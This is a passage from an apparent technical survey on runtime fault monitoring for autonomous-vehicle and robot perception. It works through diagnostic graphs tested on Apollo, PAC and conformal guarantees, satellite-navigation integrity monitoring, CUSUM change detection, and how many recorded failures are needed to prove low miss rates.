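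Noisy-OR also misrepresents errors that two detectors share. The table gives FAIL its highest probability, 99%, when both lists are wrong. But if the camera and the lidar both miss the same pedestrian, their lists agree and the comparison passes. After a PASS, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 220,000 that both lists are wrong. If joint errors were always identical, the correct figure would be about 1 in 2,200, a hundred times higher. It would be higher still if a shared cause, such as fog, made joint errors more common than if the detectors failed independently.

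The framework of Antonante and colleagues allows formulas other than Noisy-OR. A test on two lists has only four cases, so engineers could give each case its own probability of FAIL, including a low one for two wrong lists. That last probability is hard to estimate because it requires examples of both detectors failing together. Setting a separate probability for each case also becomes impractical for larger tests. A test that checks ten failure modes would need 1,024 numbers, whereas Noisy-OR needs only 20.

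### The most probable set of faults

With several tests, the monitor has to combine their probabilities. A factor graph does this by giving every possible set of faults a score:

score = ∏ (probability of each test result, given the faults) × ∏ (plausibility of the faults themselves)

The plausibility factors describe what is known without any test, such as how often the camera detector fails or how a module's failure relates to errors in its list. Dividing a score by the sum of all the scores turns it into a probability. The monitor then reports the set with the highest score.

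Belief propagation finds this set without calculating every score. Suppose both tests fail in the running example. To keep the sums short, ignore the modules, let each of the three lists be wrong 2% of the time, and use the same test probabilities as before. The algorithm calculates how well the camera–lidar test can be explained in each case, choosing the better option for the lidar list:

- Camera list right: the larger of 0.98 × 0.0975 and 0.02 × 0.905, which is 0.0956
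- Camera list wrong: the larger of 0.98 × 0.905 and 0.02 × 0.99, which is 0.887

The camera–fused test gives the same two numbers. Multiplying everything together gives 0.98 × 0.0956² ≈ 0.009 if the camera list is right and 0.02 × 0.887² ≈ 0.016 if it is wrong. The second number is larger, and the best options chosen along the way were that the other two lists are right, so the diagnosis is that only the camera list is wrong. Dividing each score by the total for all eight possible sets gives this explanation a probability of 54% and "nothing is wrong" a probability of 31%.

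If the camera–fused test passes instead, the probability that nothing is wrong rises to 82%, with 16% for a wrong lidar list and 2% for a wrong camera list. The integer program left the camera and the lidar tied in this case. The factor graph makes the lidar about ten times as likely to be at fault, because it counts the PASS as evidence. If the fusion module has copied the camera's error, the factor graph makes the same mistake as before.

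Belief propagation gives the exact answer when the graph has no loops, as here. The Apollo graph has loops because the tests compare every pair of four lists, so Antonante and colleagues repeat the calculation for 100 rounds and accept an approximate answer. A program could also score every set of failure modes in that system, since 16 failure modes allow only 65,536 sets. Linking two successive moments doubles the number of failure modes and raises the number of sets to about 4.3 billion.

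Antonante and colleagues use a structured support vector machine to learn the graph's numbers from labelled examples, adjusting them so that the true set of faults scores higher than other possible sets. The monitor can then rank explanations, but its scores may not match real frequencies, so a robot shouldn't treat a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance unless that has been checked.

### A network trained on labelled failures

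A graph neural network learns to infer the diagnosis directly from the syndrome. Its graph has a node for every failure mode and every test result. Edges connect each test result to the failure modes it checks, and connect those failure modes to one another.

Each test node starts with its result, and each failure-mode node starts with how often that failure occurred in the training data. The network converts each value into a list of 16 numbers. In each round, it updates every node's numbers from those of its neighbours, using weights learned in training. In the running example, information from both tests reaches the camera list's node in one round, and information from the camera–lidar test can reach the fused list's node in two. Most versions in the paper run for three rounds. A final layer then classifies each failure mode as active or inactive.

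This method doesn't rely on Noisy-OR, so it could learn that the camera and the lidar often fail together, but only if the training data contains such failures. The reasons for a diagnosis are also hard to read from its weights. The integer program needs no training data, and its answer is easy to check by hand.

### Limits on the number of mistakes

κ-diagnosability requires a correct answer for every possible syndrome. That is too strict for tests that sometimes fail by chance, so Antonante and colleagues define a weaker property, PAC-diagnosability. As in learning theory, PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

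Let h be the number of failure modes that the monitor classifies wrongly at one moment, counting both missed faults and false ones. A diagnostic graph is (γ, p)-PAC-diagnosable under a given method if

Pr(h ≤ γ) ≥ p

For example, a graph is (2, 0.95)-PAC-diagnosable if the method makes at most two mistakes at least 95% of the time. This property depends on the graph, the method and the conditions in which the robot operates.

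The paper's main theorem concerns the average number of mistakes. Suppose engineers test a monitor on n independent labelled samples and observe an average of ĥ mistakes. With N failure modes, the true average is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

ĥ + N × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 16 failure modes, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the added margin is 16 × √(3.69 / 2000) ≈ 0.69 mistakes. Cutting it to 0.1 would take about 47,000 samples, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

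The paper then derives a corollary about single moments. It states that the graph is (γ, p)-PAC-diagnosable with

p ≥ 1 − 2 exp( −2n ((γ − ĥ) / N)² )

This doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem's confidence is about how close the observed average is to the true average, whereas p is the share of individual moments with few mistakes. A monitor's average can be known precisely even if its performance varies widely from one moment to the next.

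Suppose a monitor with 16 failure modes makes either 0 or 10 mistakes with equal chance, for an average of 5. If engineers observe that average in 1,000 samples, the corollary gives p ≥ 0.999 for γ = 6. This means the monitor should almost never make more than six mistakes, but it makes ten half the time. Collecting more data would raise the bound on p without making it correct.

Markov's inequality gives a valid replacement. Because the number of mistakes is never negative, a monitor whose average is at most B satisfies

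Pr(h ≤ γ) ≥ 1 − B / (γ + 1)

In the counterexample, the theorem gives B = 5.69, so the monitor makes six or fewer mistakes at least 1 − 5.69/7 ≈ 19% of the time. This bound is valid but weak, since the real figure is 50%. Engineers can get a tighter bound by counting the samples with six or fewer mistakes. The same statistical argument then applies to that share, with a margin of about 4 percentage points for 1,000 samples, however many failure modes there are. If they observe 50%, they can claim at least 46%.

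Both the theorem and these replacements require independent samples, but successive moments of a drive are not independent. If a camera misses a truck now, it will probably still miss it 0.3 seconds later. If 1,000 samples consist of 100 groups of ten, with identical results within each group, only 100 samples are independent, and the margin rises from 0.69 to 2.17 mistakes. Taking one moment from each of many separate drives would avoid this but require far more driving. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the samples.

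### Tests with Apollo, 2021 and 2022

Antonante and colleagues first tested fault identification in 2021, with a monitor called PerSyS that looked for the smallest set of faults that could explain the test results. On randomly generated graphs that were 5-diagnosable, PerSyS identified every fault when there were five or fewer, as the theory predicts. It took less than 5 milliseconds on graphs of up to 25 nodes.

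Its results on a simulated car were less clear. PerSyS detected every fault in the tests with corrupted satellite readings, but it never identified the faulty modules when it used results from a single moment. With results from two successive moments, it identified both the satellite receiver and the fused position in 46.43% of cases. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving identification by adding another source of motion estimates, such as a camera, or a fusion module that rejects bad readings.

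The 2022 experiments covered obstacle detection in version 7 of Apollo, running in LG's driving simulator, LGSVL. The monitor checked the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion module, each of which output a list of obstacles. Each module had one failure mode, and each list had three: a missed or false obstacle, a wrong position, and a wrong class. The monitor compared all six pairs of lists for each kind of error, making 18 tests, which ran every 0.3 seconds.

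The researchers built ten scenarios. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. In others, another driver cut in front of the car, or the car met an overturned truck, a stationary vehicle, traffic cones, two turkeys or a cyclist. They varied the time of day and the weather, and collected 1,650 samples, reserving 165 for the final test. At one sample every 0.3 seconds, the dataset covers about eight minutes of driving.

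They compared their methods with two simple rules. One blames everything that a failed test checks. The other blames only the less trusted list and its module, using a fixed ranking with the radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera. In this table, the first three columns of results give the percentage of failure modes that each method classified correctly, and "Any fault" gives its accuracy at deciding whether anything had failed:

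| Method | Lists | Modules | All | Any fault | Average time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.72 | 83.03 | 93.30 | 76.67 | 0.79 |
| Smallest set | 93.69 | 83.18 | 91.06 | 89.09 | 3.25 |
| GraphSAGE network | 96.46 | 81.97 | 92.84 | 76.67 | 0.59 |
| GCN network | 96.01 | 81.06 | 92.27 | 71.82 | 0.63 |
| GIN network | 96.06 | 79.39 | 91.89 | 83.94 | 0.48 |
| GCNII network | 93.94 | 68.64 | 87.61 | 68.48 | 19.88 |
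| Blame the less trusted | 94.65 | 85.61 | 92.39 | 89.09 | 0.10 |
| Blame everything | 89.09 | 72.12 | 84.85 | 89.09 | 0.10 |

The paper's text gives the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.72%, but its table shows that this figure is for lists alone. The overall accuracy was 93.30%.

These accuracies overstate how well the methods work, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. The factor graph had a precision of 85.22% and a recall of 67.12%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it found 98 of the 146 active faults in the lists in the test data and made 17 false reports. A program that always answered "no fault" would have been about 92.6% accurate on lists. The smallest-set method did barely better than that, and the rule that blames everything did worse.

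The best method for identifying the failed module was to assume that the less trusted one had failed. This rule works well when the camera causes most of the errors, but it attributes the error to the camera whenever the camera and the lidar disagree, even when the lidar is at fault. The gaps between the leading methods are also small. Out of 2,640 failure modes, the factor graph classified only about 12 more correctly than GraphSAGE.

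The factor graph was much worse than the simple rules at detecting whether anything had failed. The simple rules raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, whereas the factor graph may treat a single failed test as a false alarm, as in the 72% example. When classifying lists, the factor graph was right about whether there was a fault in 88.48% of samples, but when classifying modules it was right in only 64.85%, so it often marked a list as wrong without marking the module that produced it as failed. Antonante and colleagues recommend a simple rule for detection and the factor graph for identification.

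Linking two successive moments raised the factor graph's overall accuracy only from 93.30% to 93.60%, but the best method's precision on lists rose from about 90% to 97%. The average running time was 2.53 milliseconds in the paper's table and 3.8 in its text. Both are negligible compared with the 0.3 seconds between tests.

Results varied widely across the ten scenarios, so an average over them hides large differences. With two linked moments, the factor graph found 79% of the listed faults in the turkey scenario, while the smallest-set method found 9%. In a scenario with a school bus at a junction, the factor graph found 42% and the smallest-set method 43%. However, the factor graph identified only 3% of the module failures in that scenario, compared with 43% for the smallest-set method.

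The paper's PAC bounds are less reassuring than its description of them. It reports that most methods should make fewer than one mistake with high probability. If the bound uses the 165 test samples, the formula gives the factor graph an upper limit of about 1.1 mistakes for modules and 1.7 for lists, at 95% confidence. These limits also assume independent samples, which may not hold because the researchers split the samples at random, so a training sample and a test sample could come from the same drive, 0.3 seconds apart.

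The deer scenario was not in the training data, so it is better evidence that the factor graph can handle a new situation. The average warning there was 7.54 seconds, and the average identification accuracy was 93.75%, equivalent to one wrong classification out of 16.

### What the simulator left out

The simulator provided the correct list of obstacles at every moment, so Antonante and colleagues could label thousands of failures automatically. However, they produced the labels by applying the monitor's own three comparisons to each list and the true one. A list that omits a pedestrian and contains one false obstacle has the right number of entries, so the label for missed or false obstacles would be "inactive". Mistakes that the labels share with the monitor's tests therefore don't lower the measured accuracy.

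The camera detector was trained on real images from a public Waymo dataset, but the experiments used computer-generated ones, which may have caused some of its errors. Real cameras, lidars and radars also have faults that a simulator may not reproduce, such as dirt, reflections and interference, and these determine how often two sensors fail together. The radar's high place in the fixed ranking may not hold on a real car.

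The monitor also didn't control the car in the deer runs. The researchers compared the warning time with the calculated stopping time but didn't test whether braking on every alarm would make the car safer. They listed tests on real data as future work.

### Work since 2022

No one appears to have independently replicated the Apollo experiments, but later research addresses several of their weaknesses. One is the way they label modules that receive bad input. Antonante and colleagues count a module as failed whenever its list is wrong, so a fusion module that accurately passes on a camera error counts as failed too.

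*MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software in a simulator, separates a module's own errors from those it inherits. To judge the module that predicts how objects will move, it shifts the true path by the perception system's error and compares the prediction with the shifted path. If perception places a pedestrian 1 metre too far to the left, and the predicted path is also 1 metre too far to the left, the prediction matches the shifted path, so the fault lies in perception. The comparison needs the true positions, so a robot can't do it on the road, but it could provide better labels for training a monitor.

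Other researchers create faults deliberately so that they know the cause. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) models faults such as a blocked camera lens or a misaligned lidar, and looks for those that cause a safety violation by the vehicle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers 94 open-source routines for corrupting camera, radar and lidar data. They produce faults of graded severity in bursts of successive frames and label every faulty frame. Researchers could assign each burst entirely to training or to testing, so that no fault is split between the two.

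*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system should output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control inputs to make faults easier to detect and tell apart. A monitor that only reads a fixed list of test results can't use the robot's movements this way.

A fault in the program code requires different tools. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a method of searching for faulty code in driving software such as Apollo. In one example, the repair restricts a distance check to lanes that involve a change to the left or right. Engineers can correct such an error by editing a line, but a detector may miss a pedestrian even when no line of its code is wrong.

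## How often a monitor misses failures or raises false alarms

Failures are far rarer in ordinary driving than in the Apollo experiments, so the same monitor's alarms are much less likely to be correct there.

### Rare failures and frequent checks

Suppose a camera detector processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one frame in 100,000 contains a real failure. A monitor catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other frames. The monitor then raises about 360 false alarms an hour, while a real failure occurs once every 2.8 hours on average, so about one alarm in a thousand is real.

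If 15% of frames contained a failure, as in the data used to test TRIM, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Precision on such a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on the road. For half of its alarms on the road to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 frames to about 1 in 105,000 without losing any detections.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent from frame to frame. In the table below, 1% of frames are wrongly marked as suspicious, and an unbroken run of them counts as one alarm. The "bursts" column assumes a 90% chance that one such frame is followed by another, as might happen when low sun shines into the camera for a second.

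| Suspicious frames needed | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, errors in bursts | Minimum added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 36 | none |
| 2 | 3.6 | 32 | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 0.036 | 29 | 0.2 s |
| 10 | practically 0 | 14 | 0.9 s |

If errors are independent from frame to frame, waiting for three frames before raising an alarm cuts false alarms to one in 28 hours, but if errors come in bursts, it removes only about a fifth of the false alarms. Waiting for ten frames would still leave 14 false alarms an hour with bursts, and it would delay the alarm by 0.9 seconds, in which a car at 108 kilometres per hour travels 27 metres.

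The rule also makes the monitor miss every failure that lasts only one or two frames. If a failure lasts exactly three frames and the monitor has an independent 95% chance of detecting it in each, the monitor catches the failure only 86% of the time. A longer failure gives it more chances, unless its misses are also correlated. For example, a monitor that doesn't react to pedestrians in dark clothing will probably give no warning in any frame that contains one.

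### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation engineers have dealt with rare and dangerous errors for decades. An aircraft's satellite receiver usually gets signals from more satellites than it needs, and receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks whether those signals agree. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on the method, begins with two readings of a single coordinate. Normally, each reading has an independent error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the readings are 0 and 10, the best estimate is their average, 5. The test statistic is

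t = (10 − 0) / √2 ≈ 7

Without a fault, t would follow the standard normal distribution, and a value this far from zero would occur less than twice in a trillion checks, so the receiver raises an alarm. If both readings contained the same error of 10, t would be unaffected and the receiver would detect nothing. RAIM engineers call faults that affect many satellites of one system at once "wide faults", and GLONASS, the Russian system, has had two.

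A test like this shows that something is wrong, but a pilot also needs to know how large an undetected error could be. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines four quantities for this purpose:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate without a warning.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming too large and the warning.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit. Definitions differ on whether to count only errors without a timely warning, as *Advanced RAIM* does.
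- The protection level is a bound, which the receiver calculates during operation, that the error exceeds with at most the permitted probability.

The receiver can't measure its actual error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is higher, the system is unavailable for that operation, even if the position is accurate.

For one kind of satellite-guided landing approach, the alert limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, the time to alert is 6 seconds, and the integrity risk must be below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. False alarms also have a limit, because losing guidance during an approach is dangerous. *Advanced RAIM* puts this limit at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds for the receiver's algorithm, equivalent to about one interruption in 1,000 hours, whereas the monitor in the first example raised 360 false alarms in one hour.

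The chapter calculates the protection level PL from this equation:

2Q(PL / σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ) / σₖ) = R

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, R is the permitted risk, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the estimate from all readings. For each possible fault k, pₖ is the probability of the fault, σₖ is the standard deviation of a second estimate that leaves out the readings the fault affects, and Tₖ is the largest gap between the two estimates that doesn't trigger an alarm.

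Suppose a vehicle has three independent readings of its position along a road, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a fault probability of 10⁻⁴, and R is 10⁻⁷. The standard deviation is 0.58 metres for the average of all three readings, 0.71 metres for the average of any two, and 0.41 metres for the difference between those two averages. If engineers accept 6 false alarms in 100,000 checks, divided equally among the three comparisons, T is 1.74 metres.

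Two or more readings are faulty with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The engineers can choose not to monitor for this case and subtract it from R, which leaves 7 × 10⁻⁸ for single faults. The first term of the equation is negligible here, so

3 × 10⁻⁴ × Q((PL − 1.74) / 0.71) = 7 × 10⁻⁸

Q must then be 0.00023, which corresponds to 3.5 standard deviations. This gives PL = 1.74 + 3.5 × 0.71 ≈ 4.2 metres. If the alert limit is 5 metres, the vehicle can use its position estimate.

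Suppose the true position is 100 metres and the readings are 100.2, 99.6 and 103.4. The average is 101.1, or 99.9 without the third reading. These differ by less than 1.74 metres, so there is no alarm even if the third reading is faulty. The error is 1.1 metres, well within the protection level, which has to allow for faults like this one that are too small to detect.

The result depends heavily on the assumed fault rate. If each reading is faulty with probability 10⁻³, the probability of a double fault is 3 × 10⁻⁶, thirty times the permitted risk. The vehicle must then monitor for pairs of faults too, and the protection level rises to about 5.4 metres, above the alert limit. If a single cause can give all three readings the same error with probability above 10⁻⁷, no protection level meets the target.

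### Protection levels for lidars and cameras

The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) explains that the permitted risk should come from a hazard analysis of everything that could go wrong. A robot's designers can do the same analysis, but finding error models and fault rates for a lidar or a camera is harder. *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024) observes that integrity monitoring has received little attention in visual navigation.

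In *Recursive Integrity Monitoring for Mobile Robot Localization Safety*, Arana, Hafez and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to a robot that finds its position from mapped landmarks, such as tree trunks. The typical fault is a wrong match, for example when something moves in front of a landmark and the robot mistakes it for the landmark. For each possible set of faults, they multiplied the probabilities that the faults occur, that the position error exceeds the alert limit of 1 metre, and that the fault detector raises no alarm.

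The risk calculation uses the fault size that makes the risk greatest, rather than a typical size. Suppose a small fault has a 0.1% chance of causing a dangerous error and a 99% chance of escaping detection, while a large fault has a 99% chance of causing one and a 0.1% chance of escaping. In both cases, the risk of an undetected dangerous error is the product of the two chances, about 0.1%. If a medium-sized fault has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous error and a 30% chance of escaping detection, the risk is 15%, so the calculation uses that size.

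In their field data, reducing the lidar's range from 25 to 20 metres raised the risk significantly, because fewer trees were in view. *Localization safety validation for autonomous robots* (Arana, Hafez and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of calculation before a mission to check whether a planned path is safe, so operators could avoid a route with too few landmarks.

The weakest assumptions concern how often faults occur. The 2019 paper assumes a probability of a wrong match, usually about 10⁻³, based on limited experiments, and assumes that each landmark fails independently. But a passing lorry can affect two landmarks at once, and fog can affect both a camera and a lidar, so joint faults may be far more common than independence implies. More information can make wrong matches rarer. For instance, *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU*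 uses the brightness of the returned laser light, which can help distinguish an aluminium pole from a pedestrian.

Cameras have a similar problem with repeated features, such as rows of identical windows, which can produce ambiguous matches. *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (Mohanty, Gupta and Gao, 2021) accounts for these matches in a method that estimates position and integrity risk together. On real data, the method's position error stayed below 11 metres, which is small enough to help find a street but far too large to keep a car in its lane. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) compares camera images with a lidar map and calculates separate bounds for sideways, forward and vertical errors. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) is a more recent paper on cameras.

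*Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that protection levels based on the normal distribution are usually overconfident for robots, because real sensor noise is complex and engineers tend to assume that it is very small. Its method assumes only that each error stays within a known limit. For example, if motion data puts a robot between 9.5 and 10.5 metres along a corridor, and the lidar puts it between 10.1 and 10.7, the robot must be between 10.1 and 10.5. The method combines limits like these in three dimensions, using ellipsoids instead of intervals.

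In the experiments, the true position was always inside the bound. This is encouraging, but successive positions on a few routes are far from independent tests. The bound also depends on the assumed error limits. If a lidar error exceeds its limit, the robot may be outside the bound and get no warning.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes a way to locate vehicles in road tunnels with cameras and acoustic sensing along optical fibres. It calls its error bound a "candidate" until tests have shown how often the bound contains the true error, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it gives a warning. The same label would fit many error bounds for cameras and lidars.

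### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

A protection level needs a model of the errors. Conformal calibration instead sets an alarm threshold from held-out examples, without assuming any particular distribution. It works with any score that tends to be higher when the module is wrong, such as an error predictor's output.

Suppose engineers will accept a monitor that misses 20% of failures. They proceed as follows:

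1. They collect failures that they didn't use to train the monitor, each from a separate drive. Here there are n = 9.
2. They compute each failure's alarm score and sort the results: 0.31, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.77, 0.85, 0.93.
3. They find the largest whole number k for which k / (n + 1) is no more than the permitted miss rate. Here k = 2, because 2/10 = 20%.
4. They set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, 0.42. The monitor raises an alarm at that score or above.

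The nine scores divide the scale into ten intervals. If the next failure is of the same kind as the first nine, its score is equally likely to fall in any of these intervals. The monitor misses the failure only if the score falls in one of the lowest two, so the probability of a miss is 2/10.

With k = 1, the threshold is 0.31 and the miss rate is 10%. This is the lowest rate achievable with nine failures, unless the monitor sounds constantly. With n failures, the lowest achievable rate is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% rate requires at least 19 failures.

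This procedure doesn't limit false alarms. To limit those, engineers calibrate the threshold on examples without a failure. If the highest score in nine successful drives is 0.50, a threshold just above 0.50 gives at most a 10% chance of a false alarm on the next successful drive. But keeping the miss rate to 20% requires a threshold of 0.42. This monitor can't guarantee both limits, so the engineers would need a score that better separates failures from successful drives.

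### Calibrated warning systems since 2021

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a system that warns a driver when another vehicle will come too close. An existing program, Trajectron++, predicted how nearby vehicles would move, and the score was a weighted distance to them. The data came from real drives, with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and about 16,000 from another public dataset. The study used only one trajectory from each scene because trajectories in the same scene are related.

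Each experiment used about 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration and was repeated 100 times with different random splits of the data. The average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound. The false-alarm rate was well below 1% on the Boston and Singapore scenes.

A second experiment predicted whether a simulated robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With a target of 10%, the figures were 10% and 4%. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate still met its bound, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps. The guarantee can therefore hold for a score that contains no information, and only the false alarm rate shows whether the score is useful.

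Two papers from 2025 apply conformal calibration to flight. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* counts a failure as missed unless the warning comes at least 0.25 seconds before it, so the guarantee includes some time to react. The monitor learned from 50 unsafe simulated flights at a time, and its miss rate on 500 test flights was below the bound. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* describes a quadcopter warning system that needs only 25 unsafe flights. It uses all 25 both to learn and to calibrate, so the lowest possible miss rate is 1/26, or 3.8%. A method that sets aside 10 flights for calibration can't go below 1/11, or 9.1%.

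*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for robots controlled by a single network that turns images and instructions into actions. The calibration uses only successful runs, and the detector's threshold can change during a run. The conformal guarantee limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm, but not the share of failures the detector misses. Because a conformal guarantee may cover only one of these error rates, it helps to check which one a paper's guarantee covers.

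### What the guarantee leaves open

The method requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent examples from the same conditions satisfy this. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and the failures that might occur next.

If engineers collect 19 independent failures and use the lowest score as the threshold, the miss rate averages 5% across calibration sets, but a particular set can give a worse result. There is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 5% (0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38) and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. With 59 failures, the chance of a true miss rate above 5% drops below 5%. This much stronger guarantee is close in form to the PAC bounds for diagnostic graphs, but it requires about three times as many failures.

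Luo and colleagues found this kind of variation too. With a target of 4%, the miss rate across their 100 splits had a variance of 0.0019, or a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is slightly larger than the target. They call this variance low and take it as evidence that misses are not strongly correlated. Chance alone would produce roughly the same variance with about 50 dangerous situations each for calibration and testing.

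An average miss rate can also hide conditions in which the monitor does much worse. Suppose 90% of failures happen in dry weather, where the monitor misses 2%, and 10% happen in rain, where it misses 32%. The overall miss rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but the guarantee doesn't apply separately to a particular rainy hour or crossing. Luo and colleagues list guarantees for specific conditions as future work.

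Correlated misses matter more to a company with a large fleet than to an individual driver. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will never be in more than one collision, so a driver may not care whether the monitor's misses are correlated. In a large fleet, the same fog could cause misses in many cars on one morning.

Their experiments don't test what happens in a new city. They shuffled all the scenes in each dataset before splitting them, so both cities were in the calibration data and in the test data.

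### When conditions change

A robot's operating conditions change with the season, the place and the age of its sensors. If fog lowers the alarm score of every failure by 0.15, the threshold of 0.42 from the earlier example misses four of the nine calibration failures instead of one, and the original calibration does not reveal this increase.

The threshold in Luo and colleagues' method depends only on the dangerous examples, so the guarantee still holds if dangerous situations become more or less common but otherwise stay the same. The share of alarms that are correct still changes, as in the first example of this section.

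*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes methods that give more weight to calibration examples from conditions similar to the new ones. In the rain example, if half of all failures now happen in rain, the miss rate rises to 17%. Engineers who know the new share of rain can give the rainy examples more weight and lower the threshold accordingly. Weighting can't help with snow if the calibration set contains no snowy examples.

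Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold during operation. Their method changes the error rate αₜ used to set the threshold after every result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here α is the target rate, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. Errors make the method more cautious, and correct results slowly relax it. Over a long period, the share of errors approaches the target no matter how the data changes. This guarantee is again about an average, so errors may still cluster in the minutes after a change.

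The method could react reasonably fast when used for false alarms. With α = γ = 0.01, it guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the target after 10,000 frames, or 17 minutes at 10 frames a second. The robot has to find out whether each alarm was justified, perhaps from what it sees a moment later.

For missed failures, the same method is nearly useless if failures are rare. The robot first has to discover that it missed a failure. With the same settings, two misses in a row would push αₜ below zero, and the monitor would sound constantly. Bringing αₜ back to zero would take at least 98 caught failures, which at one failure every 2.8 hours means more than 270 hours of continuous alarm. A smaller step would avoid this but make the method react more slowly to a real change.

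Sequential change detection doesn't need to know which outputs were wrong. It watches for a lasting change in something the robot can measure, such as how often the camera and the lidar disagree. A standard method, CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

CUSUM keeps a running total of ln(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)), where p₀(xₜ) is the probability of observation xₜ under normal conditions and p₁(xₜ) is its probability after the change. It resets the total to zero whenever the total becomes negative, so the total tends to stay near zero until the change happens and then rises. CUSUM raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. If the observations are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least eʰ frames.

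Suppose the two sensors normally disagree in 1% of frames, and a dirty lens raises this to 5%. A disagreement adds 1.61 to the total, and an agreement subtracts 0.04. To average no more than one false alarm in 100 hours, h must be about 15.1. After the lens gets dirty, the total rises by an average of 0.041 per frame, so the alarm takes about 370 frames, or 37 seconds. If disagreements jumped to 50%, a test set up for that change would raise the alarm in about one second. Disagreements that come in bursts would cause more false alarms than this calculation predicts.

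An alarm that takes 37 seconds comes too late to save a pedestrian on the crossing, but it can stop a car from driving all day with a dirty lens. The alarm means that the old calibration may no longer apply, and engineers need new examples of failures to restore the guarantee. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because their method needs only about 50. At one failure every 2.8 hours, collecting 50 takes about 140 hours of driving in the new conditions, and someone has to find and label them.

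### Proving that misses are rare

If a monitor has caught every one of n recorded failures, how high could its true miss rate still be? With a miss rate of p, the probability of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the failures are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all 30 failures in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10% at 95% confidence, which is why Luo and colleagues say that such a result can't prove a miss rate below 5%. They also estimate that a conventional proof of a miss rate of ε needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, their formula gives about 600 examples, even if the monitor misses none. The exact calculation gives only 59, so their method still has an advantage, but a smaller one than they suggest.

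The number of failures required grows quickly as the target gets stricter:

| Miss rate to prove | Independent failures needed, with no misses | Hours of driving at one failure in 2.8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 160 |
| 1% | about 300 | 830 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 8,300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 83,000 |

A single miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing that the miss rate is at most 1% would then take about 470 failures. Changing the detector may also make the earlier failures irrelevant, because the new version can fail in different ways.

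If a camera system misses the same deer in 25 consecutive frames, that counts as only one failure, because the frames aren't independent. Simulators and deliberately corrupted images can easily provide thousands of failures, but they can demonstrate a low miss rate only for the kinds of failure they produce. A monitor that catches 30,000 simulated lens blockages may still miss the system's failure to detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume.

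The rate of undetected failures is the perception failure rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate, so neither part has to meet the safety target alone. If perception fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, an undetected dangerous failure happens once in 100,000 hours. Proving the 1% miss rate takes about 300 failures, which would take 300,000 hours on the road to collect at this failure rate.

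Two monitors that each miss 1% of failures would together miss 0.01% if their misses were independent. Engineers would need about 30,000 failures to show this directly. The misses may not be independent, because fog, shared training data and unfamiliar objects can cause both monitors to miss the same failure.

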